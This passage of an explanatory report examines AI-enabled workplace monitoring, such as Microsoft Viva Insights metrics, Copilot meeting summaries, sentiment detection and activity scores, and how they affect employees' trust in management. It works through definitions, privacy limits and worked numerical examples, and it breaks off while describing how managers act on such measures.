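# Workplace surveillance and algorithmic management: how AI-enabled monitoring of work and time affects employees' trust

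## What counts as workplace surveillance, and what trust means here

Workplace surveillance is the collection and processing of information about workers in order to influence or manage them. Long before computers, employers made people clock in, counted and weighed what they produced, and paid them by the piece. *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (Ball, 2021), a literature review for the European Commission, treats all of these practices as surveillance. Office work now runs through shared calendars, email, chat and video calls. These tools leave trace data, such as meeting invitations, message times, log-ins and other records that build up as a by-product of the work. Software, increasingly using AI, can turn these records into collaboration analytics, which are measures of how people spend their time and communicate.

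Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how monitoring affects employees and their trust in the people they work for. Some of the disagreement is about what the words mean. A study of recorded calls in a call centre and a study of calendar statistics may both be called studies of "monitoring", and two surveys of "trust" may have measured different people's trust in different things.

### Monitoring, surveillance and algorithmic management

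Much of the vocabulary goes back to *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. It covered typists, telephone operators, claims clerks and others whose keystrokes and call times were counted by computer. The Office defined electronic work monitoring broadly, as the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". To estimate how many people it affected, the Office narrowed the term to statistics that employers used to evaluate individuals. This excluded the records a computer makes when someone logs on, opens a database or deletes a file, which nearly every organisation with a shared computer system had.

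The choice of definition mattered a good deal. A work-measurement expert in health insurance told the Office that computers gathered statistics on about 80 percent of the people in that industry, but that employers used the data to measure individual performance for only about 20 percent. The Office's staff also had trouble asking about monitoring with a yes-or-no question, because some workers did not know they were being monitored and some firms collected the data without using it to evaluate anyone.

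Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, trace today's research term, electronic performance monitoring, to the Office's phrase. The review *EPM 20/20* gives a newer definition, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information that "directly or indirectly relates to job performance". The word "indirectly" makes this definition broad. It covers the number of insurance claims a clerk processes, which relates directly to the clerk's performance, and also the number of hours an engineer spends in meetings, which relates to performance only through some theory about what meetings are for.

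Writers differ on whether "surveillance" means something different from "monitoring". According to Ball, psychologists and scholars of organisational behaviour mostly write "monitoring" and ask whether it works and how much it causes stress or leads employees to game the system. Sociologists and employment-relations scholars write "surveillance" and ask about power, resistance and whether managers' control is legitimate. Ball uses the words interchangeably. Eurofound (2021), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, separates them, describing monitoring as generally limited to work activities and surveillance as more intrusive because it also includes information from outside work.

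Eurofound's usage is closer to ordinary speech. Lyon (2022), a sociologist, traces the word's negative connotations in *Surveillance* largely to the mid-twentieth century, to Nazism, authoritarian communism and George Orwell's novels, and notes that watching over people can also protect them. The neutral sense is more practical for sorting through evidence, because Eurofound's requires deciding that a practice is intrusive before calling it surveillance, and intrusiveness is one of the things the studies are meant to measure. In the neutral sense, a manager who reviews call recordings with a call-centre worker to help that worker improve is conducting surveillance (the example is Ball's), even if nobody objects. According to Ball, objections tend to start when employers collect more data than is proportionate, when they want exact data on things other than performance, such as facial expressions,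 or when monitoring reduces the autonomy and trust that people already had.

Algorithmic management is a newer term, first applied to work outside the office. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined it in *Working with Machines* for software that takes over managerial functions, together with the institutional arrangements around that software. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers, checked the drivers' accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, and read driver forums and company posts. The apps did several things a manager would otherwise do. They matched drivers with passengers and gave the driver 15 seconds to accept, showed a map of areas where prices had surged to draw drivers there, and tracked passengers' ratings and each driver's acceptance rate. A driver with low figures could lose access to the platform.

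These drivers were independent contractors who chose their own hours and had little direct contact with anyone at the company. Most office employees have a human manager, so in an office the software is more likely to do part of the manager's job than all of it. The term "algorithmic management" has therefore broadened to cover software that does all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. It nearly always involves surveillance, because the software needs data about the people it directs. Surveillance often happens without algorithmic management, as when a manager reads a log and draws her own conclusions.

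### When a calendar or a chat tool becomes surveillance

Under Ball's definition, surveillance requires someone to gather and analyse data and then use the results to influence the people the data describe. Whether an office tool counts therefore depends mainly on why its data are collected and how they are used. A definition based only on the existence of data would cover every employer with an email server, because almost any office tool holds information about its users.

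Other features determine how much monitoring weighs on the employee. Ball, drawing on Stanton's 2000 review, includes who reviews the data and makes judgements from it, how long records stay in an employee's file, and whether a poor result leads to punishment or help. Ravid and colleagues (2020) propose that the effects of monitoring depend on its purpose, invasiveness, synchronicity (roughly, its timing) and transparency. Kalischko and Riedl add whether the data describe an organisation, a department, a team or one person.

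Together, these give a workable test with five parts: who sees the data, whether they can identify a person, why they look, how long the records are kept, and what happens to the person as a result. The test leaves out transparency because, as Lyon observes, spying involves secrecy but surveillance need not. Announced and hidden systems therefore both count, though employees may feel very differently about them. The table gives typical answers for five common arrangements, but a particular employer's settings could change any of these answers.

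| Arrangement | Who sees it | Person identifiable? | Purpose | How long it lasts | Consequence | Surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar visible to colleagues | Colleagues and manager | Yes | Finding a time to meet | As long as the entries remain | None intended | No, until someone uses it to check on a person |
| Private report on one's own meeting hours | The employee | Yes, to the employee | Managing one's own time | Depends on the tool | Whatever the employee decides | No, if the employer cannot see it |
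| Team average shown to a manager | Manager | Not directly | Planning, or judging the team | Depends on the tool | New staffing, targets or rules for the team | Disputed |
| Individual score used in appraisal | Manager, personnel staff | Yes | Evaluation | As long as the personnel file | Pay, promotion, discipline | Yes |
| Searchable meeting transcript | Participants and anyone else with access | Yes, with their words | Notes and recall | Until someone deletes it | None intended | Not at first; yes once someone searches it to assess a person |

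The individual score clearly counts as workplace surveillance, since it meets even the Office of Technology Assessment's narrow definition. If software produces the score and the appraisal relies on it, it is also algorithmic management.

Colleagues open a visible calendar to find a free hour, but a manager can use the same entries to check whether somebody's week looks full enough. Only the purpose and the likely consequence differ. Using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for is called function creep, and it can happen without anyone planning it. The Office of Technology Assessment described a Midwestern bank whose data processing department wanted to know whether its computers responded quickly enough. It installed a device to log every database inquiry, with its time, type, duration, terminal and user, and sent itemised reports to managers in the rest of the bank.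 The managers found the reports useful for planning schedules, justifying requests for staff and measuring how long individual employees took over a transaction. At least some departments ended up using them to monitor work.

A private report, which only the employee can see, is hard to classify as surveillance or not. Its designer presumably hopes it will change the employee's habits, and on a literal reading of the definition that is already influence. But only the employee can act on it, which makes it more like a bathroom scale than a supervisor. This holds only if the employer really has no access, which an employee can seldom check.

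Unlike the other arrangements, a meeting transcript records what people said, while a calendar shows only that they met. Employers listened to what employees said long before there were transcripts. In what the Office of Technology Assessment called "service observation," a supervisor listened in on a call with a customer and judged whether the employee was courteous and correct. Because a person had to listen, employers could monitor only a limited number of calls. A searchable transcript loosens that limit because a manager can search many meetings for a name or phrase, even months later. Software can also do some of the judging. Ball cites sentiment analysis of employees' communications as a recent example, one with a risk of false positives.

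By Ball's requirement, a transcript that nobody reads is only a record, not surveillance. That requirement may be too narrow. Lyon allows that surveillance may make people visible even when nobody is deliberately paying attention to them in particular, and an employee who chooses her words with the transcript in mind is already responding to a possible use of it, even if nobody ever uses it. The table's "not at first" is therefore the least certain of the five verdicts.

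### The dispute over team averages

Suppose a manager sees only that her team spent an average of 22 hours a week in meetings. Is she conducting surveillance of anyone?

The argument that group averages count as surveillance starts from the definition Ball takes from Lyon's earlier work, which covers information "whether personally identifiable or not". Lyon's reason is that institutions often use surveillance to sort people into categories and then treat them as members of those categories. A manager who reads a group's average and imposes a weekly day without meetings changes every member's week without seeing any names. The software must also hold a figure for each person to compute the average, and someone may later decide to look at those figures.

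A small group's average can also reveal one person's data. If a team of four averages 20 meeting hours and a fifth person joins, the average might rise to 22. If the other four members' hours haven't changed, the manager can easily calculate that the newcomer had 5 × 22 − 4 × 20 = 30 meeting hours.

The Office of Technology Assessment's working definition, by contrast, excluded group statistics altogether. In a survey of 110 organisations that Alan Westin conducted in 1982–84, between 80 and 90 percent collected individual performance statistics on at least some workers, but about a quarter of those organisations said they used them only to assess groups, plan for busy periods or justify the cost of their systems. Counting this as surveillance would put ordinary planning in the same category as individual appraisal and make the category of little use. Kalischko and Riedl do call the group-level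 practice monitoring, but they argue that it invades privacy less as the group grows, and that department-level data reveal hardly anything about individuals unless the department is very small. They also report that Microsoft scaled back the "productivity score" features in its office software after privacy campaigners complained that managers could use them to track individual employees.

Lyon's 2022 article does not settle whether a team average counts as surveillance. He defines surveillance in terms of attention to "personal details", but also argues that digital surveillance often reaches far beyond identifiable individuals. It is probably better to count a team average as surveillance when someone uses it to manage that team, and to treat the team's size as a measure of how much the average exposes any one member. "Surveillance" is a neutral term here, so this classification does not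 imply wrongdoing. It does mean that a study of individual tracking cannot simply be used as evidence about team dashboards, or vice versa.

### What trust is, and what it rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is the usual starting point for defining trust. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the trusting party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so an employee shows trust when she is willing to risk telling her manager about a mistake.

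Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and from predictability, and both distinctions matter for monitoring. People can cooperate without trusting each other, for instance when a powerful manager will punish anyone who misbehaves, so nobody has to rely on anyone's goodwill. Employees can also predict what a boss will do without trusting the boss. If they know the boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, they keep bad news to themselves. A workplace can therefore run smoothly, with everyone complying and no surprises, and still have very little trust.

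Trustworthiness is a judgement about the other party, and Mayer and colleagues rest it on three grounds:

- Ability is competence in the matter at hand. It does not carry over from one domain to another: a company may rely on an analyst's technical work and still keep that analyst away from an important customer.
- Benevolence is the other party's wish to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
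- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. An employer who consistently puts profit before everything else has a principle, but has no integrity in the eyes of an employee who rejects it.

How employers use workplace data can damage employees' belief in their ability, benevolence or integrity separately. A manager who mistakes a quiet chat log for idleness, when the employee spent the afternoon writing, shows a lack of ability, even if she is kind. One who reads the log correctly but saves it to justify a dismissal shows a lack of benevolence. Function creep damages perceived integrity, because the employer gave one reason for collecting the data and used it for another. Mayer and colleagues hold that a perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, though they treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and don't specify how low each can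 fall before trust suffers.

They add that people differ in their general propensity to trust, even before they know anything about the other party. Two employees may therefore react differently to identical software for reasons unrelated to it. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when a newcomer can ask others about a manager's honesty but has little evidence of the manager's goodwill, and that benevolence matters more over time. They left these propositions for others to test. If the propositions hold, a new employee has less evidence than a long-serving one for judging what a dashboard is for.

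### Whose trust, and in whom

Studies of monitoring use the single word "trust" for at least four different things.

Most worries concern the employee's trust in management. Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model fits this kind of trust imperfectly because it describes one individual trusting another, whereas "management" may mean a team leader, a personnel department or a board. An employee can trust her team leader completely but distrust the head office that bought the monitoring software.

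Felt trust is an employee's belief that management trusts them. This belief can be mistaken, as when a team leader trusts her staff but the company installs activity tracking for everyone, and the staff reasonably conclude that someone suspects them. Employees may also feel distrusted and still think management is honest and competent, so a questionnaire about felt trust does not measure trust in management, or vice versa.

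Managers' trust in employees also matters, often before any monitoring begins. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance*, a case study of a UK local council, reviews earlier research in which managers introduced surveillance because they doubted that people would work properly without it. The same research reports that surveillance can then lower employees' trust in management, so trust is both a cause and an outcome of monitoring. This makes survey results hard to interpret. If trust is lower in closely monitored workplaces, the monitoring may have lowered it, or managers may have introduced more monitoring where trust was already low.

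Trust in the software differs from the other kinds because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party whom the trusting person perceives "to act and react with volition", which excludes a keystroke counter. An employee can still be confident that the counter is accurate and does what the employer says it does. The council study describes something similar at the level of the organisation, where managers justify surveillance by building confidence in procedures, systems and technologies rather than in anyone's character. Because the definition depends on perception, though, an employee who believes an AI system has intentions of its own might trust or distrust it in the full sense. With most monitoring tools, employees can judge the software and its makers on ability, but benevolence and integrity apply to whoever decides how to use the output, so an employee may believe the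 figures on the dashboard and still dread what her manager will do with them.

### Why the definition makes trouble

The closing words of the 1995 definition, about the ability to monitor or control, put trust and surveillance at odds before anyone has collected any data. Mayer and colleagues describe control mechanisms as ways of reducing the risk in a relationship, and where there is no risk, trust is unnecessary. They write that trust has to take the place of supervision in self-directed teams, where a supervisor cannot practically observe everyone.

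On a strict reading, monitoring and distrust are partly linked by definition. If a researcher measures a manager's trust by her willingness to leave people unwatched, no survey is needed to show that managers who monitor more trust their staff less. The word "irrespective" supports a looser reading, in which a manager trusts her staff if she would be willing to depend on them with or without the means to check. She might then keep records for billing or safety and still trust them. On this reading, monitoring is weak evidence of distrust, and one has to ask why she does it.

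Monitoring also makes it harder for a manager to learn whom she could trust. When a monitored employee works hard, she cannot easily tell whether he is conscientious or only careful while he is being monitored. Mayer and colleagues make the general point that when someone is predictable because of strong controls, people may no longer be willing to depend on that person once the controls are removed. A manager who never removes the controls does not learn whether she could trust the employee without them.

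The definition works quite differently for the employee. Surveillance reduces the employer's exposure to her but increases her exposure to the employer, who now holds records that could affect her pay or her job. She needs more trust in management than before, but whether she will have it is an empirical question that the definition doesn't answer. She also cannot monitor or control the employer. When her employer tells her that the report on her meeting hours is private, or that nobody will search the transcripts for her name, she usually can't check, and still has to decide whether to speak freely in the next meeting.

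## How software turns calendars, meetings and messages into measures of people

Collaboration analytics start with events that a computer can log automatically, such as someone accepting an invitation, sending an email or speaking into a microphone. Software attaches each event to a person, converts it into minutes or a count, and adds up the results over a week or a group. The conversion rules matter a great deal, and few employees see them. Microsoft publishes many of the rules behind Viva Insights, its product for analysing how people use Outlook, Teams and its other office software, so Viva Insights is a good system to examine.

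### From calendar entries to hours

Microsoft defines more than a hundred measures of working behaviour for Viva Insights. One of the simplest is meeting hours, which the software calculates from a meeting's length in the Outlook calendar, even if the person never joins the meeting in Teams. According to Microsoft's *Glossary for advanced analysis*, an employee has attended a meeting if she organised it, joined it on Teams, or accepted the invitation and left the time marked as busy. Someone who accepts an invitation but doesn't go can therefore still be counted as attending.

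The software identifies after-hours work using the working hours each person has entered in Outlook. If someone hasn't entered any, it defaults to Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. A person who works from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. but has never entered her hours will therefore appear to work late whenever she answers email at 6 p.m.

Outlook does not record how long an email took to write, so the software estimates it. Microsoft's *Meeting and communications insight reference*, which explains figures that employees see about themselves, lists five minutes for each email sent, two and a half minutes for each email opened and 30 seconds for each chat message sent. Chats that a person only reads add no time. If the person turns to another email before the allotted time is up, the software counts only the time that passed for the earlier one. It treats all the chats a person sends within 15 minutes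 as one.

SWOOP Analytics, another vendor, also allots five minutes to each sent email. It concedes in *How you spend your time in M365* that such conversions will never represent reality perfectly. Five minutes may be about right for an average email, but it is nearly always too short for a lawyer who writes long ones. Because nearly all the errors in estimating her time are underestimates, they don't cancel out over a week.

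Time for concentration has several definitions. "Available-to-focus hours" are the working hours left after meetings and scheduled calls. "Uninterrupted hours" include only blocks of an hour or more in which the person attended no meeting or call and neither read nor sent a message. The glossary's entry on fragmented calendars describes focus time as blocks of at least two hours without meetings, regardless of messages.

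Employers can also change what the software counts. Microsoft lets them write rules to exclude certain meetings, such as those with more than 100 participants, so two companies that both report "average meeting hours" may have counted different things.

### An invented week

Marta, a hypothetical analyst, has kept the default hours of 8 to 5, which add up to a 45-hour week including lunch. All the figures here are illustrative.

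| Day | Meetings in her calendar | Times when she handles messages | Working time with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9–10, 1–2 | 8–9, 12–1, 4–5 | 10–12, 2–4 |
| Tuesday | 10–12, 2–4, and 7–8 p.m. | 8–10, 12–2, 4–5 | None |
| Wednesday | 9–10 | 8–9, 1–2 | 10–1, 2–5 |
| Thursday | 9–12, 2–3 | 8–9, 12–2, and six emails sent ten minutes apart from 8 p.m. | 3–5 |
| Friday | 2–3 | 8–9, 4–5 | 9–2, 3–4 |

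Marta has 13 meeting hours, 12 of them inside working hours. Her after-hours collaboration totals an hour and a half, made up of the one-hour Tuesday evening meeting and six emails counted at five minutes each. Her time for concentration is 33 hours (45 − 12) if it means available-to-focus hours, 29 if it means meeting-free blocks of at least two hours, and 18 if it means uninterrupted hours. Tuesday adds five, four and zero hours to these totals, respectively.

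The software could not log some details of Marta's week. She skipped the Wednesday meeting, though she had accepted it. From ten to twelve that day, she taught a new colleague at her desk to run the monthly forecast. The software counts those two hours as uninterrupted time, which Microsoft describes as time for deep thinking. The six emails on Thursday were one-line approvals that took her about a minute in total. On Saturday she spent three hours writing a report, then went for a walk and worked out why last month's forecast had been wrong. The software counts none of Saturday's work because she didn't meet, call or write to anyone. Her evening and weekend work actually came to more than four hours.

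Microsoft accurately calls its measure after-hours *collaboration*, but a manager who reads it as after-hours *work* will wrongly think Marta had a quiet weekend. The figures are better at showing large changes over time. One skipped meeting would not explain a rise in her meeting hours from 13 to 25.

### From messages to a map of contacts

The same records can show who deals with whom. Microsoft counts two people as having had a reciprocal interaction if, within four weeks, they had a one-to-one meeting or an unscheduled call, one answered the other's email or chat, or both attended a meeting of 15 people or fewer. Emails to more than 19 recipients and group chats of more than nine people don't count. The software needs only names and times for this, not content.

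From these links it classifies relationships. A colleague who also deals with many of Marta's other colleagues is a "strong tie". One who deals with few of them is a "diverse tie", and Microsoft regards such people as good sources of new information. There is also an influence score, which rises with how well connected a person is to other well-connected people. This resembles a standard measure in network research, eigenvector centrality, which makes each person's score proportional to the sum of her contacts' scores, weighted by how much she deals with each:

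x_i = (1/λ) Σ_j a_ij x_j

Here x_i is person i's score, a_ij is the amount of contact between i and j, and λ is a constant that makes the equations consistent. Because the scores depend on one another, the computer solves for them all at once.

Calendar and message data record contact, and "influence" is an interpretation of that contact. An assistant who arranges the directors' meetings could score very high on a measure of influence, whether or not anyone asks for her opinion. The data may also show a strong tie between two people who spend a month quarrelling by email, and none between two who share an office and talk all day.

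### The Productivity Score dispute and what followed

In autumn 2020 Microsoft released Productivity Score, which rated organisations on how they used its software. At first, administrators could also look up named employees and see, for example, on how many of the past 28 days each had sent email or used chat. In November Wolfie Christl, an Austrian privacy researcher, attacked the feature as a tool for workplace surveillance, and the press reported his criticism.

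On 1 December Microsoft announced that it would remove the names and report the communication and meeting measures only for whole organisations. It later renamed the product Adoption Score. The new name suits the data better, since counting the days on which people send email can help an IT department judge whether employees use the software it pays for, but is a poor measure of productivity.

Viva Insights, a separate product, gives employees a personal report that neither their manager nor the system's administrators can see, according to Microsoft's *Viva Insights app in Teams and on the web*. Managers see team figures. Analysts whom the employer appoints can work with one row of data per person, with codes in place of email addresses. The codes do not guarantee anonymity. Names can appear to analysts if the employer chooses to upload them, as Microsoft employee Jake_Caddes (2023) explained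 in *Viva Insights Privacy Policies*. Even without names, a row may include the person's department, level, manager and hire date, and often only one employee fits the combination.

Employers can let people opt out of these rows. According to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, opting out removes a person's meeting, email, call and chat measures from the row-level results. But their data still go into group figures, and records of how they use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, stay available row by row.

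Microsoft has since reduced some of what employers see by default. Since autumn 2024, Viva Insights has left out meetings marked as private or confidential, as Microsoft announced in *Sensitive meetings to be excluded from Viva Insights metrics* (2024). In *Viva Insights web app* (2025), Microsoft told administrators that the calendar, email and chat measures would be off by default for new customers and for existing customers who had not been using them. An administrator can switch them on for the whole organisation.

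Other changes have gone the opposite way, making figures available for smaller groups. In November 2021 a Microsoft employee told customers that a manager needed a team of at least ten to see team figures, and that administrators could not lower that minimum. Ten is now the default, and administrators can lower it to five, including the manager, according to Microsoft's *Configure manager settings*. Microsoft also cut the default minimum group size for its dashboard on Copilot use from 25 to ten, and the lowest setting allowed there is also five.

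Microsoft also announced in August 2025 that it would replace managers' ready-made reports on working habits in Teams with one on their team's use of Copilot (zachminers, 2025, *Manager insights coming to Viva Insights web app*). Analysts could still send managers team reports on collaboration and meetings. From July 2026, managers no longer needed a Viva Insights licence to see team views (Microsoft, 2026, *Copilot Analytics*). The named score of 2020 has gone, but more managers can see figures for smaller groups, and those figures increasingly cover how their staff use AI.

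### How an average can expose one person

Minimum group sizes don't prevent the subtraction that revealed a newcomer's meeting hours in a team of five, because it works in larger groups too. Suppose ten people average 5 hours of after-hours work a week. One leaves, and the remaining nine average 4.5. The weekly total has fallen from 50 hours (10 × 5) to 40.5 (9 × 4.5), so the person who left worked 9.5.

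Both groups are well above the minimum of five, but the minimum applies to each group separately, and the two groups differ by one person. A manager who can get figures for two overlapping groups can make the same comparison without anyone leaving. In the smallest team Microsoft allows, she can also subtract her own hours to get a total for the other four.

The result is exact only if the nine worked the same hours in both periods. If each of them had cut back by 0.2 hours, the leaver's true figure would be 7.7 hours, and the manager's estimate would be 1.8 hours too high. An analyst can avoid this problem by running two queries for the same week, one with the person and one without.

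One defence is to add small random errors to the figures before anyone sees them. Differential privacy is a mathematical way of deciding how large the errors must be to hide any one person's contribution. Microsoft's *Differential privacy* describes its use in an older version of the software. If the software shifted each average in the example by up to 0.3 hours, the estimate for the leaver could be wrong by as much as 10 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.3 = 5.7 hours, which would make it nearly useless, but the averages would still be accurate enough for planning.

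Microsoft's claim that differential privacy makes it impossible to discern any individual's activities in managers' reports is too strong. The method limits how much a reader can learn about one person, and this limit weakens with every further figure the system releases about the same people.

### From meeting audio to summaries and talk time

Microsoft Teams transcribes the speech in a meeting and labels each passage with its speaker. A language model then turns the transcript into notes and a list of tasks. Microsoft stores the notes and tasks in the participants' mailboxes, so written records of the conversation exist in several places.

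If someone also records the meeting, the recap becomes more detailed. According to Microsoft, markers along the recording show who spoke and when, so a user can jump to a particular person's remarks. Other markers show each user when somebody mentioned her name and when she joined or left. By default, everyone in the meeting can open the recording, transcript and AI recap, but the organiser can restrict access through a setting Microsoft introduced in 2024, according to Petri's *Organizers can manage access to meeting transcripts, recordings, AI-generated recap, and Copilot*.

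The software calculates talk time from the speaker labels by adding up the length of each person's passages. It can also divide that figure by the total for everybody to get the person's share. The labels can be wrong when several people share a microphone in a conference room. Even a correct figure has no obvious meaning, since a person who speaks for half the meeting may be chairing it, presenting her work or talking for too long.

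Microsoft's Speaker Coach tells users how long they spoke in a meeting and points out repetitive language. Microsoft states that nobody else can see the report, including the user's manager and the company's IT staff. The service discards the audio and transcript it used as soon as the meeting ends. But if the meeting was also recorded, markers on the recording show when each person spoke, so a colleague with access could still estimate anyone's speaking time, though with more effort than reading a report.

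### From message text to warnings

Some employers scan messages for leaks of confidential data, harassment or breaches of financial rules. The simplest systems look for words on a list. Viva Insights uses a mild version of this for its "urgent email hours", which depend on keywords in subject lines. More elaborate systems use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely each message is to be a breach. The software flags every message that scores above a threshold, and a person reviews them.

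A detector can classify most messages correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose employees send 100,000 messages, 100 of which are real breaches, and the detector catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other messages. It would correctly flag 90 messages and wrongly flag about 2,000, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If a fraction p of messages are breaches, and the detector flags a fraction s of the breaches and a fraction f of the innocent messages, then the chance that a flagged message is a breach is

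sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When breaches are rare, the false-alarm rate (f) affects the proportion of correct flags far more than the share of breaches caught (s). Catching all 100 breaches would hardly improve that proportion. To make half the flags correct, the employer would have to cut false alarms from 2 percent of innocent messages to about 0.09 percent.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another detector with the same accuracy reviewed the flagged messages, and its errors were independent of the first one's. It would keep 81 of the 90 breaches and only about 40 of the false alarms, so about two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the errors probably overlap, because a sarcastic message that one program misclassifies may well be misclassified by another. A human reviewer who can read the whole exchange is a better second check, but the employer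 would then have someone reading about 2,000 innocent messages.

Counting flags per person makes the problem of false alarms worse. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, an employee who sends 1,000 harmless messages can expect about 20 flags, while one who sends 100 can expect about two. A manager who ranked employees by flags would mostly be ranking them by how many messages they send.

### Guessing at tone and emotion

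Sentiment software scores text from negative to positive, and tone software measures vocal features such as pitch. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that employers now track the tone and pitch of employees' conversations with customers. It also reports that Patty, a chatbot Burger King has put into cashiers' headsets, checks whether they say "please" and "thank you".

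Patty's task is much easier than judging emotion, because anyone can replay a recording to check whether a cashier said "thank you". Replaying it can't establish whether she was annoyed, so developers have to train and test emotion software on other evidence, usually listeners' opinions of how the speakers felt or the speakers' own reports. A program that agrees with listeners has learned to predict their opinions, which can be wrong.

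The signals are also ambiguous. "Great, another reorganisation" contains a positive word but is probably a complaint. People may raise their voices because the line is bad, or speak flatly because they are tired or working in their third language. Software can correct for differences between people by comparing each person with her usual way of speaking, but this still doesn't show why her voice changed.

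Microsoft has since limited how Copilot judges people in Teams meetings. *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024), from the trade site Office 365 for IT Pros, explained that Copilot would infer participants' emotions and evaluate participants from what they said. Administrators could block this only for a chosen group of users. In March 2026 Microsoft extended the block to everyone, according to the site's *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026). Copilot now declines to answer questions such as who made the most positive contribution to a meeting.

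The block covers only one assistant in one place, so it does not stop someone from copying a transcript into another AI system and asking the same question. EU law goes further in one respect by largely banning AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices.

### From keystrokes and location to activity scores

Activity monitoring uses cruder signals, such as whether someone is typing, moving the mouse, using a particular program or standing in a particular place. A basic score is the share of working minutes with some keyboard or mouse input. If software detects input in 312 of the 480 minutes in an eight-hour day, the score is 65 percent. More detailed products classify programs as productive or unproductive. Presence indicators similarly show a person as "away" after some minutes without input.

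Such a score can be wrong in either direction. An employee who spends an hour reading a printed contract looks idle. Another can look busy by tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch, a workaround mentioned in Scientific American. Location data have the same weakness, because a badge swipe shows that someone entered the building but not what they did there.

Timings of whole tasks leave out why a task takes long, though they seem closer to real work. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the pharmacist Lannie Duong says her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and questioned why she took so long with each patient. She was adjusting medicines for people with chronic diseases, often through an interpreter.

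Researchers have also used these signals to estimate more than how busy people are. In *TrustmeWatcher*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the computer activity of 17 office workers over 10 to 28 workdays each. The workers also rated their mood, stress, tiredness, engagement and productivity at intervals during the day. A model predicted these ratings, on scales from 0 to 6, from program, keyboard and mouse use in the preceding hour and patterns over the past day and week. It was a research tool for giving employees feedback, and the trained model ran on the employee's own computer.

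The team tested the model on later days that were not used for training. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for predicting each person's own average every time. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.88 and 0.92 points on the scale, so the activity data improved the prediction by about 0.04 of a point. The test included only 17 people and about a tenth of their days, so even that small gain may not recur elsewhere.

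To their credit, Yu and colleagues reported the harder comparison as well as random guessing, which scored 5.8. A vendor with the same model could truthfully advertise an 87 percent reduction in error compared with random guessing. An employer considering a product that promises to detect stress or disengagement should ask how much better it does than each employee's own average. Yu and colleagues also point out that records of computer activity leave out meetings and off-screen work, and that the type of program in use can't establish what a person intended.

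Employers may also want the raw records for purposes other than scoring people, as Meta's programme for recording employees' computer activity shows.

### What language models have added

A manager can search a transcript for a name in seconds, but until recently she had to read all of it to learn what people had said. At 150 spoken words a minute, Marta's 12 hours of daytime meetings would produce about 108,000 words, which would take a fast reader more than seven hours to read. No manager would do that every week for every member of a team.

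Language models can read the text for a manager, and each additional summary costs the employer almost nothing once it has paid for the software. In 2026, AI recaps came with a Teams subscription at $10 per user per month or a Copilot subscription at $30, according to the trade publication UC Today. Copilot can also condense up to eight meetings into a single audio summary.

Summaries can also centre on individuals. Copilot has summarised Teams meetings since 2023, but from March 2026 users could choose a "speaker summary". The engineering firm Arup (2026) tells its staff that this gives each attendee a section on what that person said, and recommends it for tracing each stakeholder's position after a client workshop. Users can also write their own instructions for a summary. The chosen format applies automatically to later meetings in a series. A manager who chooses the speaker summary once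 for a weekly team meeting will regularly get a written account of what each member of her team said, perhaps without thinking of it as monitoring. The feature is on by default for eligible users, according to itelio's *Microsoft Teams*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators.

Copilot can use only material that the user already has permission to open, so a manager cannot use it to search her staff's private mail. It also refuses to judge people, which removes the most obvious abuse. But a manager can ask what an employee promised in each of the last six meetings and which of those tasks remain open. These are factual questions, and the answers could go straight into an appraisal. The manager makes the judgement herself, but from facts the model selected.

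That selection can be wrong. Microsoft warns that its audio recaps may contain inaccuracies, and a summary can attribute a remark to the wrong person or leave out the condition attached to a promise. An employee can correct such errors if she can check the transcript. By November 2026, Microsoft (2026) had made it possible to produce an AI summary without keeping a transcript. This leaves managers with less of what people said to search, but an employee who disputes the summary may have only her own memory as evidence.

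## How managers use the measures, and how common this is

A figure on a dashboard changes nothing at work until a manager or automated software acts on it. Some managers never open the dashboard, while some online labour platforms suspend a worker's account as soon as a score falls too low. Surveys of how common monitoring is often count both cases in the same total, so the percentages are easier to interpret once readers know how a measure becomes a decision.

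### From a figure to a decision

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, lists 15 uses of management software in its policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* It divides the software into tools that instruct, monitor and evaluate workers. Instruction tools allocate shifts, tasks or clients. Monitoring tools record data such as hours, speed, location, fatigue or the tone of a phone call. Evaluation tools set targets, rank people on a leaderboard, and reward or penalise them.

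One number can serve all three purposes. For example, software might record that an insurance clerk takes 11 minutes on each claim (monitoring), compare this with a target of nine minutes (evaluation), and send her only the simple claims the next morning (instruction).

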